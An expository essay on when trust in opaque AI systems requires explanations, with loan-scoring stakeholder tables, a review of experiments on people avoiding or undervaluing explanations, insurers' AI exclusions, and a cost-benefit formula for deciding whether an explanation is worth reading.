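# Trust and understanding in deployed AI systems: how interests, risk aversion and cost decide when an explanation is needed

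## What it means to trust a system without understanding it

People act every day on film recommendations, credit scores and suggested diagnoses from artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose workings they cannot follow. To trust such a system is to be willing to accept its output and act on it, although the output may be wrong and cause a loss. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by the philosopher Andrés Páez (2019), describes a case in which hardly anyone wants an explanation. Amazon recommends books and Netflix suggests films on a simple rule: if you liked this, you might like that. As long as the suggestions are accurate, users and companies are content and don't look for the mechanisms behind them, because the effort would outweigh the benefit. Many researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making these systems easier to understand,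 have nonetheless assumed that trust comes from explanations.

Páez makes an exception for developers in a footnote, without giving a reason. In a later chapter, *Transparencia, explicabilidad y confianza en los sistemas de aprendizaje automático* (2025), he describes opacity as an obstacle for developers who want to improve a system's performance or find its biases. A viewer who gets a poor film suggestion can pick another film, but the developer has to find out why the suggestion was poor. So the user, who acts on the output, and the owner, who deploys the system, can do without an explanation that the developer needs.

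### Trust, risk and reliance

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2021) treat risk as a precondition for trust. The person must consider some outcome undesirable and believe that it is possible but not certain. The paper's example is a credit score. The loan officer who uses it and the applicant may both trust the system, but they risk different losses. The officer risks a later default, while the applicant, the affected person, risks being refused or charged a higher interest rate than she deserves. Because trust requires risk, we learn little about it by asking people in an experiment whether they trust a system on a trivial task where they already know the answer.

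The definition comes from work on trust between people in organisations. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) starts from a 1995 formulation in which trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Visser and colleagues conclude that a person can therefore trust an AI system to be correct without being able to retrace how it reached its output.

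Trust also has to be in something specific. Jacovi and colleagues call this the contract, meaning the behaviour that the person expects the system to keep up, and they want developers to state it openly. They illustrate the point with a classifier that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. A loan officer could still use it if an explanation revealed a pattern in the errors. For example, with invented figures, the system might be right about four in five applicants in one group and one in five in another group of the same size. Its overall accuracy would still be 50 per cent, but the officer would know where to accept its verdict. She would be trusting her own ability to tell the good outputs from the bad. An explanation can therefore add to a single accuracy figure, although here the officer could have learned the same thing from a table of error rates for each group, without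 anyone looking inside the system.

Whether someone trusts a system is a separate question from whether the system deserves it. Trust is warranted when it rests on the system's actual reliability for the purpose. Jacovi and colleagues propose a causal test, in which one measures people's trust, makes the system better or worse, and measures their trust again. If it does not change, it was based on something other than reliability. Their example is a user who trusts a system because of its polished interface. The interface is a fair sign of quality, since well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but this user would go on trusting the system after its predictions had become bad. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even though she may never be harmed by it if the system happens to be good.

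Trust can be warranted without understanding. A patient may believe a doctor because she cites respectable studies or because she has a long history of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic when it comes from a visible reasoning process that matches the person's idea of good reasoning, and extrinsic when it comes from observed results. Someone who trusts a system without understanding it has extrinsic trust, which can be fully warranted if the system was evaluated on cases like those the person will use it for. A layperson who doesn't know what good reasoning about a specialised task looks like will not gain intrinsic trust in a model, however readable it is.

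Reliance is the observable act of following a system's output, whatever the person feels about it. Overreliance is following an output that is wrong, and researchers can measure it as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports that some philosophers would use only the word "reliance" for machines, because they hold that real trust needs a partner with motives such as good will. On their view, people rely on an AI system much as they rely on a chair. These philosophers may well be right about the concept, but a doctor who has to accept or overrule a suggested diagnosis faces the same choice under either word.

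The gap between attitude and behaviour matters more in practice. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but then revised their judgements about as much after advice from either. In other cases, people say they trust a system but do not use it. Usage figures are therefore poor evidence of trust, and survey answers are poor evidence of what people will do.

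### Opacity and kinds of understanding

An opaque system is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow. In his 2025 chapter, Páez separates two sources of opacity. A company may keep the workings secret, as does the owner of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Or the system may be too complex for anyone to follow. In a deep neural network, the input passes through many layers of connected units, and the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the others, so a reader could not work out why the network produced a given output even from a full list of its parameters. A court could remove the first source of opacity by ordering disclosure, but not the second. Páez also notes that a system can be fairly transparent to its developer and wholly opaque to its end user.

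In this field, an explanation usually means any information given to a person about why a system produced an output or how it works. Páez thinks this usage is too loose. In the philosophy of science an explanation has to be true, and explanations of opaque systems can't meet that standard because the usual tools replace the original model with a simpler one and explain that instead. In *Axe the X in XAI* he cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would just be the original model. He prefers to speak of understanding, which can rest on a useful simplification. A subway map shows distances and tunnel positions inaccurately, but passengers can find their way with it because it has the right lines, stations and interchanges. He adds that people must know where the simplification breaks down, because otherwise it can mislead them.

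Páez uses an alarm clock to distinguish mechanistic from functional understanding. The clock beeps because a circuit has closed between the buzzer and a power source, and also because its owner set it to wake her at a certain hour. Mechanistic understanding means knowing the parts and processes that produce an output, such as the circuit. Functional understanding means knowing what a thing is for and which inputs go with which outputs, without knowing its inner workings. Nearly everyone who uses an alarm clock has functional understanding, which is enough to wake up on time.

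The film viewer is in the same position. She knows that the service suggests films she may like and that her viewing history affects the suggestions. Páez draws on psychological research indicating that functional reasoning takes less mental effort than mechanistic reasoning and makes people readier to assume that similar inputs will lead to similar outputs. That assumption is often correct, but Páez worries that it fails under dataset shift, when a system is used on cases that differ from those its developers built and tested it on. He adds that a record of past accuracy cannot settle who is to blame for a harmful decision. For these reasons he thinks explainable AI should aim for more than functional understanding, though he accepts that functional understanding is enough for Amazon's customers.

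People also differ in what they want to understand. An applicant may want to know why a bank's system refused her loan, whereas a regulator may want to know how the system treats applications in general. Some tools list the features that weighed most in a single decision, and others build a simple stand-in for the whole model, such as a short decision tree. Páez argues that understanding a decision and understanding the system are less separate than this division of tools implies. He gives the example of a person who has often heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming but cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity ceased. That person knows the cause but does not understand the warming, because understanding brings the ability to answer what-if questions. Similarly, if the bank tells the loan applicant only that her income counted against her, she cannot work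 out whether a higher income would have changed the result. To understand the decision, she needs some grasp of the system, at least of how it treats cases similar to hers.

### The case for explaining each decision

Páez opposes the view that people need an explanation of a decision before they can trust it. He attributes this view to Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), among others. Their paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, an early and widely used explanation method. LIME uses only the system's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of one input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records how the system's output changes. It then fits a simple model to those results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and shows the user the few features that mattered most. In one example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. LIME lists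 sneezing and headache as reasons for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as a reason against it, and a doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it, and they argue that accuracy scores are a weak basis for deployment. Their best evidence is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier would probably do much worse on posts from anywhere else.

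The example shows that an explanation can expose a fault that an accuracy figure doesn't show. But the explanation was useful because it lowered trust, and it most helped people choosing or repairing a classifier, which fits Páez's exception for developers. Ribeiro and colleagues also claim less than Páez says. They call understanding the reasons behind predictions "quite important" in assessing trust, not a necessary condition of it.

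The stronger belief, that explainability fosters trust, is nonetheless common. Páez finds it in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and in AI4People, a 2018 ethical framework. Visser and colleagues report that many studies assume it and that attempts to confirm it have had mixed results.

### Páez's argument

Páez considers the case most favourable to his opponents, in which an opaque model has a consistent record of accurate predictions and its user has received a clear explanation of its behaviour and understands it as well as anyone in her position could. He argues that she still may not trust it, because trusting it means deciding to accept an output and act on it. That decision depends on her interests, goals, resources and aversion to risk as well as on the evidence, so people who differ in these respects will decide differently on the same information. He concludes that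 there is "no simple correlation" between explanation and trust.

Two people can both know how often a system is wrong and still be right to make different decisions about following it. Suppose it is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, and each person gains 10 when the output is right. If the first person loses 50 when it is wrong, following the system brings her an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7 per case, so she should follow it. If the second person loses 500, his average is 9.5 − 25 = −15.5, so he should not. An explanation would not change either decision if it left them both unable to tell which 5 cases are wrong.

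Risk aversion, the preference for a certain loss over a gamble with the same average loss, can lead people with equal stakes to make different choices. Suppose two people each face a 5 per cent chance of losing 500, an average loss of 25, and either can pay 30 for a check that catches every error. A person who considers only the average loss will decline the check, while a sufficiently risk-averse person will buy it, and neither has misjudged the system.

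Evidence supports the premise that such personal factors matter. Everett and colleagues cite a review of more than 500 studies in 62 countries that places attitude to risk among the most consistent predictors of trust in AI. They also cite evidence that people trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves, apparently because someone else would be the one hurt. People are also less likely to regard an AI system's unfair decision as unjust when they benefit from it. Interests can therefore distort a judgement as well as justify it, and Páez's observation that people *will* decide differently does not establish that each of them decides well. Two people can reasonably reach different decisions about the same system because their possible losses differ, but not because one of them wants to believe the system is fair.

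On this argument, explanations have no fixed effect on trust. In the 2025 chapter, Páez gives three reasons, drawn from the work of Lena Kästner and colleagues. A person who already trusts a system completely cannot come to trust it more. An explanation may reveal a flaw and so reduce trust, as it did with the newsgroup classifier. A person who cannot follow the explanation, or cannot use it to assess the system, may trust the system just as much as before.

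The best-case argument shows only that accuracy and an explanation together are not *sufficient* for trust. Showing that an explanation is not *necessary* requires a case of reasonable trust without one, and the book and film recommendations provide it. Philosophers disagree about how far this case extends. Páez holds that reliability can produce trust by itself only where the balance of costs and benefits makes the search for mechanisms pointless. Baron goes further in the exchange that Robertson (2025) takes up in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, holding that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have sound inductive grounds, meaning a good enough record to generalise from. Fan replies that such systems cannot be proper objects of trust because they are opaque, and Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

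Páez also left open whether classical decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, can give an adequate account of trust in AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) has since applied the theory to reliance, which it defines as the probability that a person follows the system's recommendation. It compares people's results with those of an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task. This separates the loss caused by following the system too often or too seldom from the loss caused by failing to distinguish between cases. The researcher must put a value on each outcome, which is easy in an experiment with fixed payoffs but much harder in a clinic.

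Páez refers to a cost-benefit relation but does not work one out, so he shows that the answer varies but not how to reach it in a particular case. Anyone deciding whether to act on an opaque system's output, or judging someone else's decision to do so, has four questions to answer. Who relies on the system, and what does each of them stand to lose? Would an explanation benefit those people enough to justify the time and money it takes? Is the evidence of the system's accuracy good enough for the cases in which they will use it? And if they do get an explanation, does it lead them to accept fewer wrong outputs?

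## Who relies on the system and what each party stands to lose

A loan-scoring system estimates how likely each applicant is to fail to repay, and several parties gain or lose by that estimate. The loan officer, who receives it first, is the user, and her bank is the owner. The developer is often an outside company, and the applicant is the affected person. An insurer pays some of the claims against the bank, and a regulator can fine the bank or stop it from using the system. One party can hold two of these positions, as a small lender does when it writes its own scoring program.

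The bank discovers that a score was too favourable when the borrower defaults. But if a score was too harsh, the bank refuses the applicant and never learns that they would have repaid.

Even an accurate score can serve one party and hurt another. Suppose a bank earns 1,000 when a borrower repays and loses 6,000 when she defaults. It breaks even at a default risk of one in seven, or about 14 per cent. An applicant with a 15 per cent risk would bring it an average of 0.85 × 1,000 − 0.15 × 6,000 = −50, so it refuses her. This is the right decision for the bank, but 85 out of 100 such applicants would have repaid, and they lose a loan they could have afforded.

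The table sets out what each party has at stake in such a system.

| Party | Gain from a right output | Loss from a wrong output | What an explanation would let the party do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer (user) | Quicker decisions and fewer bad loans on her record | Blame for a default or for turning away a good customer | Compare the reasons for the score with what she knows about the applicant, and overrule it if they conflict |
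| Bank (owner) | Profit on good loans | Unpaid debts, lost customers, legal claims, bad publicity | Check that the system obeys the law, and persuade staff to use it |
| Developer | Continued sales | Repair costs and lost contracts | Find bad data or irrelevant features and correct them |
| Applicant (affected person) | A loan she can repay, or escape from one she can't | Refusal, a higher interest rate, or a debt beyond her means | Correct false data, contest the decision, or change what counted against her |
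| Insurer | Premiums with few claims | Payouts, perhaps to many lenders at once | Decide which lenders to cover and at what price |
| Regulator | Lawful lending with little need to intervene | Discrimination or reckless lending that goes unnoticed | Detect unlawful criteria and establish who is to blame |

The last column is the most useful one to fill in. If nobody can name anything a party would do differently after reading an explanation, the explanation may satisfy curiosity but has no practical value to that party. Unlike the other parties, the applicant usually has no say in whether the bank uses the system. She bears a loss without having decided to trust it, which is one reason some laws give affected people rights of their own.

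People can benefit from the gains in the table without knowing anything about the system. *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending*, which draws on a Census Bureau survey of businesses, found that banks making greater use of AI had lower default rates among distant borrowers and charged them lower interest. The likely reason is that AI helped the banks recognise creditworthy firms that they could not easily get to know in person. These borrowers did not need an explanation to benefit, but an applicant whom the same system wrongly refused would want one.

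### What the parties want from explanations

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, reviewed more than 100 publications and listed 29 things people hope to get from explanations, from fewer bugs to informed consent. They assigned these to five groups, which match the parties above except for the insurer. Users mainly want the system to be easy to use and their trust in it to match its quality. Developers want to verify that the system works and to improve its performance. Affected people want fair and ethical treatment. Owners want staff to accept the system and the law to permit it, and regulators want trustworthy systems and someone to hold accountable.

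Most of the publications asserted that explanations would satisfy these wants, and only a few tested the claim. Langer and colleagues also used common sense to match many of the wants to groups. Their list is therefore a good guide to what to ask each party, but much weaker evidence of what an explanation will do for that party.

Some of these parties' wants conflict. For an owner, the worst outcome is that staff reject a system that works properly, so a bank has reason to prefer explanations that make scores more convincing. A loan officer needs explanations that make wrong scores less convincing, and one that raised her confidence in every score would make her worse at her job, even if it pleased the bank at first. Langer and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where telling candidates why they scored badly on a test may teach them to game it. Similarly, a loan applicant who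 learns that her number of open credit accounts counted against her could close a few without becoming any more likely to repay.

Knowing whether a system has a good quality, such as fairness, is different from the system having it. If an explanation reveals that a score penalises women, the regulator learns that the system is unfair, but the system stays unfair until somebody changes it. An explanation is therefore most useful to a party that can act on it or has access to someone who can.

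In the early years of explainable AI, most explanation methods served engineers who were debugging a system. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets (2019)* observed this and gave an example from lending. Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that she resembled another person it had refused. This may help an engineer check the model, but it doesn't tell the applicant what to change before she applies again.

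The same comparison can be useful to a loan officer. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All (2019)* describes a set of explanation tools. One of them, ProtoDash, finds earlier customers whose profiles are similar to the current applicant's and whose repayment records are similar to what the model predicts for that applicant. The officer can look at those cases and judge whether they are a good match. So asking whether a system is "explainable" makes little sense without naming who will read the explanation.

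Applicants may also need different information to spot different mistakes. Researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK, designed an online experiment on credit decisions that contained either errors in the applicant's data or errors in the decision's logic. Some participants saw an overview of all the data available to the algorithm, some saw only which features mattered, and others saw combinations of the two. An applicant can spot a wrong income figure in an overview of her data, whereas a list of important features would show her only that income mattered.

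A loan officer's readiness to disagree with the AI may matter as much as having information. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

Owners say they value openness. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* repeats a figure that 85 per cent of businesses consider transparency critical to winning consumers' trust. The figure doesn't show how many of those businesses give anyone an explanation or check whether it helps. An explanation may also protect an owner's reputation without helping the people the system turns down. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which people were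 less outraged when an AI system denied loans to minority applicants than when a human did. They became even more forgiving when they learned how the algorithm had picked up its bias from historical data.

### Have insurers limited cover because AI is opaque?

Insurers price the risk of other people's mistakes, so their behaviour might show how much opacity costs. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude liabilities tied to businesses' use of AI, and it lists discriminatory credit decisions among the failures that can lead to legal trouble. The proposals differ in scope. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, WR Berkley wanted to exclude any claim resulting from any form of AI, which would include claims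 over AI loan scores. AIG's comments to Illinois regulators concerned generative AI, which produces text or images.

There is some evidence that opacity is one reason insurers are moving to avoid liability for AI. Marketing AI Institute's *The Safety Net Is Shrinking*, citing the Financial Times, says that the industry views the technology as "unpredictable and opaque". But Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which draws on the same newspaper, emphasizes systemic, correlated losses, in which many customers might suffer the same failure at once.

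Correlated failures would worry an insurer even if it understood the system perfectly. Suppose it covers 1,000 lenders, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a claim for $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the lenders fail independently, the total will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in a hundred. If they all use the same scoring model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. A list of which lenders use the same model would help the insurer far more than an explanation of why the model refused a particular applicant, which would not change these figures.

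Opacity may do more harm once someone files a claim. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* points out that brokers, the risk managers who buy policies, claim handlers and judges usually cannot tell what happened inside a "black box". It predicts that they will interpret the exclusions differently and that their disagreements will end up in court.

The insurance market had not settled on how to treat AI by late 2026. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a split market in which most insurers' policies did not mention AI. Two months later, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional errors. Other insurers were experimenting with clauses that expressly cover AI, according to the law firm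 Fenwick. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Some insurers have limited their cover. People cite opacity as one reason, but the evidence does not show that it is the main one. If a bank's policy excludes AI, the bank's own loss from a wrong score is larger than it may suppose, and it should enter that larger loss in its row of the table.

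### People who decline an explanation

Even a loan officer with a lot at stake may leave an explanation unopened because reading it takes more effort than it is worth, because she would rather not know what it contains, or because she does not see how it could help her. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) provides evidence for the last two reasons.

In Chan's main experiment, online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, and their choices could determine what happened to real loans of $10,000. They considered two unemployed borrowers, one classed by an AI system as low risk and the other as high risk. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the research, participants in the neutral group received a fixed bonus of $0.50. Those in the "lender-aligned" group earned a $1.00 bonus only if the loan was repaid, so they had the same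 interest as the lender.

*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), a registered experimental plan, called for 2,500 participants, split evenly between the two schemes. They could approve both loans, or follow the AI and approve only one. Most could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's assessment, and some could also choose whether to see the assessment itself. Chan varied the explanation's content. One version vaguely described how a neural network predicts risk. Another added the financial features behind the high-risk label, using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs by averaging how much each one adds in combination with the others. A third also included the effect of race and gender. For some participants, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an irrelevant detail, such as whether their phone numbers were odd or even.

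Roughly 80 per cent of participants chose to see the predictions, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the December 2025 version. Lender-aligned participants were more likely to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. Altiorem puts the rise in avoidance at 8.8 percentage points, while the Harvard summary gives about 10 points for a condition that drew attention to fairness. The difference between the two pay groups almost vanished when Chan hid the borrowers' demographics, and it also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial.

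Effort doesn't easily explain this pattern, because an explanation takes about as long to read whether it concerns phone numbers or race. The lender-aligned participants seem to have avoided learning that the profitable choice might be discriminatory, which would have forced them to choose between their bonus and their conscience. But more than half of all participants skipped the explanation, and the bonus scheme accounts for only about 9 or 10 percentage points of that. Most of those who skipped it would apparently have done so under either scheme, perhaps because they didn't think it was worth reading.

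Altiorem reports that participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to shift towards treating the borrowers equally when the explanation revealed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk. It also gives this as a relative increase of 40.6 per cent, which implies a rise from about 18 to about 26 per cent. Most participants therefore did not change their decision even after learning of the bias.

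In a further stage, participants could pay a small sum to reduce someone else's bonus. They penalised lender-aligned participants who had accepted a biased recommendation by 13.3 per cent of earnings. The penalties were 51 per cent higher when that person had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part. A loan officer who chooses not to see the explanation may protect her self-image, but others may judge her more harshly if they find out.

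The sums were tiny and the participants were not bankers. A professional loan officer may have a much larger bonus, which would strengthen the temptation, but she also works under anti-discrimination law and leaves records that her employer can inspect. The experiment is good evidence that a financial interest *can* turn people away from an explanation, but poor evidence of how often this happens in banks.

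### When people misjudge what an explanation is worth

Chan's second experiment removed the moral conflict. In the plan registered as *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), each of 1,000 participants had to predict whether a past applicant had repaid a loan. An AI system had labelled the applicant high risk, and participants could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label. Each participant states the most she would pay, a price is drawn at random, and she buys the explanation at that price if it is no higher than her bid. Under this standard procedure, she gains nothing by overstating or understating what the explanation is worth to her.

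After the first bid, participants learned from a free private note that the applicant had spent his two-year employment gap on an accredited training course. The AI was trained on data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had lost a job. The note was therefore a good reason to disregard the high-risk label if the gap had caused it, but irrelevant otherwise. Participants could find out which was the case only from the explanation, so the note made the explanation more valuable.

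Invented figures show how large the change can be. Suppose the gap causes half of such labels. Before the note, the applicant has a 70 per cent chance of defaulting whatever caused the label, so the participant predicts default and is right 70 per cent of the time, with or without an explanation. After the note, the applicant has a 90 per cent chance of repaying if the gap caused the label, but still a 70 per cent chance of defaulting if something else did. Without the explanation, her best guess is that he will repay, which is right 60 per cent of the time (half of 90 plus half of 30). With it, she can predict repayment in the first case and default in the second, and be right 80 per cent of the time, a gain of 20 percentage points.

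Participants bid 25.6 per cent less after reading the note, although it should have led them to bid more. Bids rose, by 23.7 per cent, only among those whom Chan had guided through the two possible cases. Many people probably felt that the note had already answered their question. Since everyone bid first without the note and then with it, some of the fall could reflect waning interest, but the guided participants bid in the same order and their bids rose. They may also have inferred from the tutorial that the researcher expected a higher bid, so the 23.7 per cent may overstate how much they had learned.

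People who combine a system's output with private knowledge, as loan officers and doctors do, may have more to gain from an explanation than anyone else, yet may decline it because they feel well informed. The experimental plan includes a way to tell whether people want an explanation because it is useful or because they are curious. Some participants would see the explanation before making their prediction and others only afterwards, when it could no longer help them, so the second group's bids could only reflect curiosity.

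### Knowledge of AI and willingness to use it

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know little about AI are generally keener to use it than people who know more. Most people they polled expected the opposite, and all 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

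Across 27 countries, those with twice the AI talent score scored, on average, about 6 percentage points lower on an index of readiness to adopt AI, or closer to 4 points lower after adjusting for income, schooling and life expectancy. A sample of 1,006 adults chosen to represent the American population took a 25-question test about AI and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they would prefer a human or an AI for tasks such as devising a recipe or a business plan. Each additional correct answer was associated with a 0.10-point weaker preference for AI. Students who knew more about AI were also less inclined to let a chatbot write their assignments.

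These effects are modest. In the five studies that compared individuals on a single overall measure, the reported statistics correspond to correlations between about −0.07 and −0.32, so knowledge of AI accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation between people.

Tully and colleagues think that people who don't know how AI works find it magical when it does something that seems to need a human mind, such as telling a funny story. The resulting awe, they think, makes these people want to use it. In one study, people who knew less about AI rated it as less capable than better-informed people did, and feared it more, which counts against the explanation that they overestimate the technology. In the American sample, the sense of magic accounted for only about 10 to 30 per cent of the link between knowledge and preference. In another study it accounted for roughly all of the link, but the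 link was very weak. The researchers measured people's knowledge but didn't change it, so they cannot say whether teaching someone about AI would make her less eager to use it.

Their last study suggests that the result would not extend to loan scoring. Less knowledgeable people were again more receptive for tasks that seem to call for distinctly human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece. But for tasks such as checking a news outlet's sources, people who knew more were more willing to hand the work over. Estimating default risk from financial data looks more like checking sources. An owner should still be careful about assuming that enthusiastic users have weighed their possible losses, because many people in these studies were willing to use a technology that they themselves considered less capable.

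### Telling the reasons apart

A bank can find out why its officers ignore explanations by changing one thing at a time. If reading them takes too much effort, more officers should read a shorter one, especially for applicants near the cut-off, where it is most likely to change the decision. An officer who would rather not know what is in the explanation will tend to skip even a single free line, and might pay to avoid it. She should be more willing to look if the bank removes the part about race and gender. If the bank shows her the full explanation anyway, she may well change her decision, whereas an officer who had rightly judged it useless would not.

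If an officer misjudges the explanation's value, her interest does not increase when she learns something that would make the explanation more useful, but it does increase after a colleague takes her through an example.

Raising the stakes is a particularly good way to find out why a loan officer skips explanations. If she is saving effort, she should look at more of them when a mistake would have worse consequences for her. If she is avoiding unwelcome news, she may look at fewer, as Chan's lender-aligned participants did, while still consulting the predictions. Shortening the explanations will do little to help in that second case, and the bank would do better to have an auditor read them or to stop tying her bonus to repayment alone.

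## Working out whether an explanation is worth its cost

A loan officer who skips an explanation may be right to do so. Reading it takes time, and it helps her only if it changes what she does with the score. She can estimate whether it is worth reading from six quantities:

- *q*, the chance that an output is wrong
- *L*, the loss from acting on a wrong output
- *d*, the share of wrong outputs that the explanation reveals and that she would otherwise have accepted
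- *c*, the cost of obtaining and reading the explanation
- *f*, the share of right outputs that the explanation leads her to reject
- *M*, the cost of each such rejection

The explanation pays when

*q · d · L > c + (1 − q) · f · M*

The left side is the average loss the explanation prevents. The right side is the cost of the explanation plus the average cost of the good outputs she rejects because of it. If an explanation made her suspicious of every score, she would catch every error but also turn away every good customer.

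The table works through two cases with invented figures.

| | Film suggestion | Loan score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the output is wrong (*q*) | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Loss from acting on a wrong output (*L*) | £2 | £10,000 |
| Share of errors revealed (*d*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of the explanation (*c*) | £0.50 | £20 |
| Share of right outputs rejected (*f*) | 0 | 0.02 |
| Cost of each such rejection (*M*) | not needed | £1,000 |
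| **Average loss prevented** | £0.30 | £250 |
| **Average total cost** | £0.50 | £39 |

The viewer should skip the explanation, even though film suggestions are wrong six times as often as loan scores. The officer should read hers, and she can be fairly sure of this even if some of her estimates are poor. With the other figures unchanged, her explanation would still be worth reading if it revealed only 8 per cent of the errors, or if it led her to reject almost a quarter of the good applicants.

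### Estimating how much an explanation reveals

An explanation is worth at most *q · L*, the value of one that reveals every error and never misleads. This maximum is 60p for the film and £500 for the loan, and a person can calculate it without knowing anything about the explanation.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose a similar first check in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They compare the best result a perfectly rational person could get using all the data on each case with the best she could get by treating every case alike. If the difference is small, no explanation can help much. In a medical example based on hospital records and chest X-rays, the data on each case improved the ideal result by about a quarter, which left room for explanations to help.

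They also prove that an explanation adds nothing for this ideal person, because a program computes it from the case data and the prediction, and the ideal person has both and can draw every inference from them. An explanation is therefore useful to people who overlook things in the data or cannot see all of it. The participants who bid for Chan's one-line explanation could not see which feature led to the high-risk label, so the explanation would have been valuable even to a perfect reasoner.

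Experiments are needed to measure how much real people gain from explanations. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies gave people explanations, which did not significantly improve their decisions. An owner without test results from her own staff should therefore assume a low *d*. She should also keep *c* low, since people in experiments with maze puzzles caught more of an AI system's errors when the explanation was easy to check.

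An explanation may hardly change behaviour. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products. Participants then saw either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation and could revise their choices. Half of them also saw a short paragraph giving the reasons for the recommendation. About 32 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios without the paragraph, and 41 per cent with it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The data are also consistent with a real effect of up to about 20 percentage points, so the experiment does not show that reasons make no difference. But even a real effect would not show that the paragraph improved anyone's decision, because it would have made people follow whichever recommendation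 they received.

### Reading selectively, and who pays

A person does not have to read every explanation. In the studies reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants' attention to an explanation depended on how surprising it was. Surprise can be a sensible guide to which explanations to read. Suppose that, for a smaller loan, a wrong score costs £1,000 and wrongly rejecting an applicant costs £100, with the other figures as before. If the officer reads every explanation, she gains about £3 per application on average.

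Now suppose that one score in ten surprises her, and that those scores contain 60 per cent of the errors. A surprising score is then wrong 30 per cent of the time, and reading its explanation gains her about £129. An unsurprising score is wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, and reading its explanation loses her about £11. If she reads only the explanations of surprising scores, her average gain rises to about £13 per application, but she will miss the errors in the scores that don't surprise her.

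Some explanations describe the system as a whole, so a person needs to learn them only once and may benefit many times. If learning how a film service chooses its suggestions takes £5 worth of time, and this knowledge prevents an average loss of 30p per suggestion, the savings exceed the cost by the seventeenth suggestion.

The result also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose 5 per cent of a bank's refusals are wrong, and each wrong refusal costs the bank £1,000 in profit and the applicant £3,000. Explaining every refusal would cost the bank £60 per applicant and correct half of the wrong refusals. The bank would gain an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × £1,000 = £25 per explanation, so it would decline to pay. If the applicant's loss is also counted, the average gain is £100 and the explanation is worth its cost. A regulator could therefore reasonably require explanations that a well-run bank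 would not choose to provide.

### Risk aversion

So far the calculation has used average losses, which take no account of risk aversion. A risk-averse person's certainty-equivalent loss is the certain payment that she would find exactly as bad as a given gamble. Economists often calculate it as

*(1/a) · ln(1 − q + q · e^(aL))*

where *a* measures her aversion to risk. The exponential makes a large loss count for more than its share, and the logarithm turns the result back into pounds. When *a* is close to zero, the formula gives the average loss, *q · L*.

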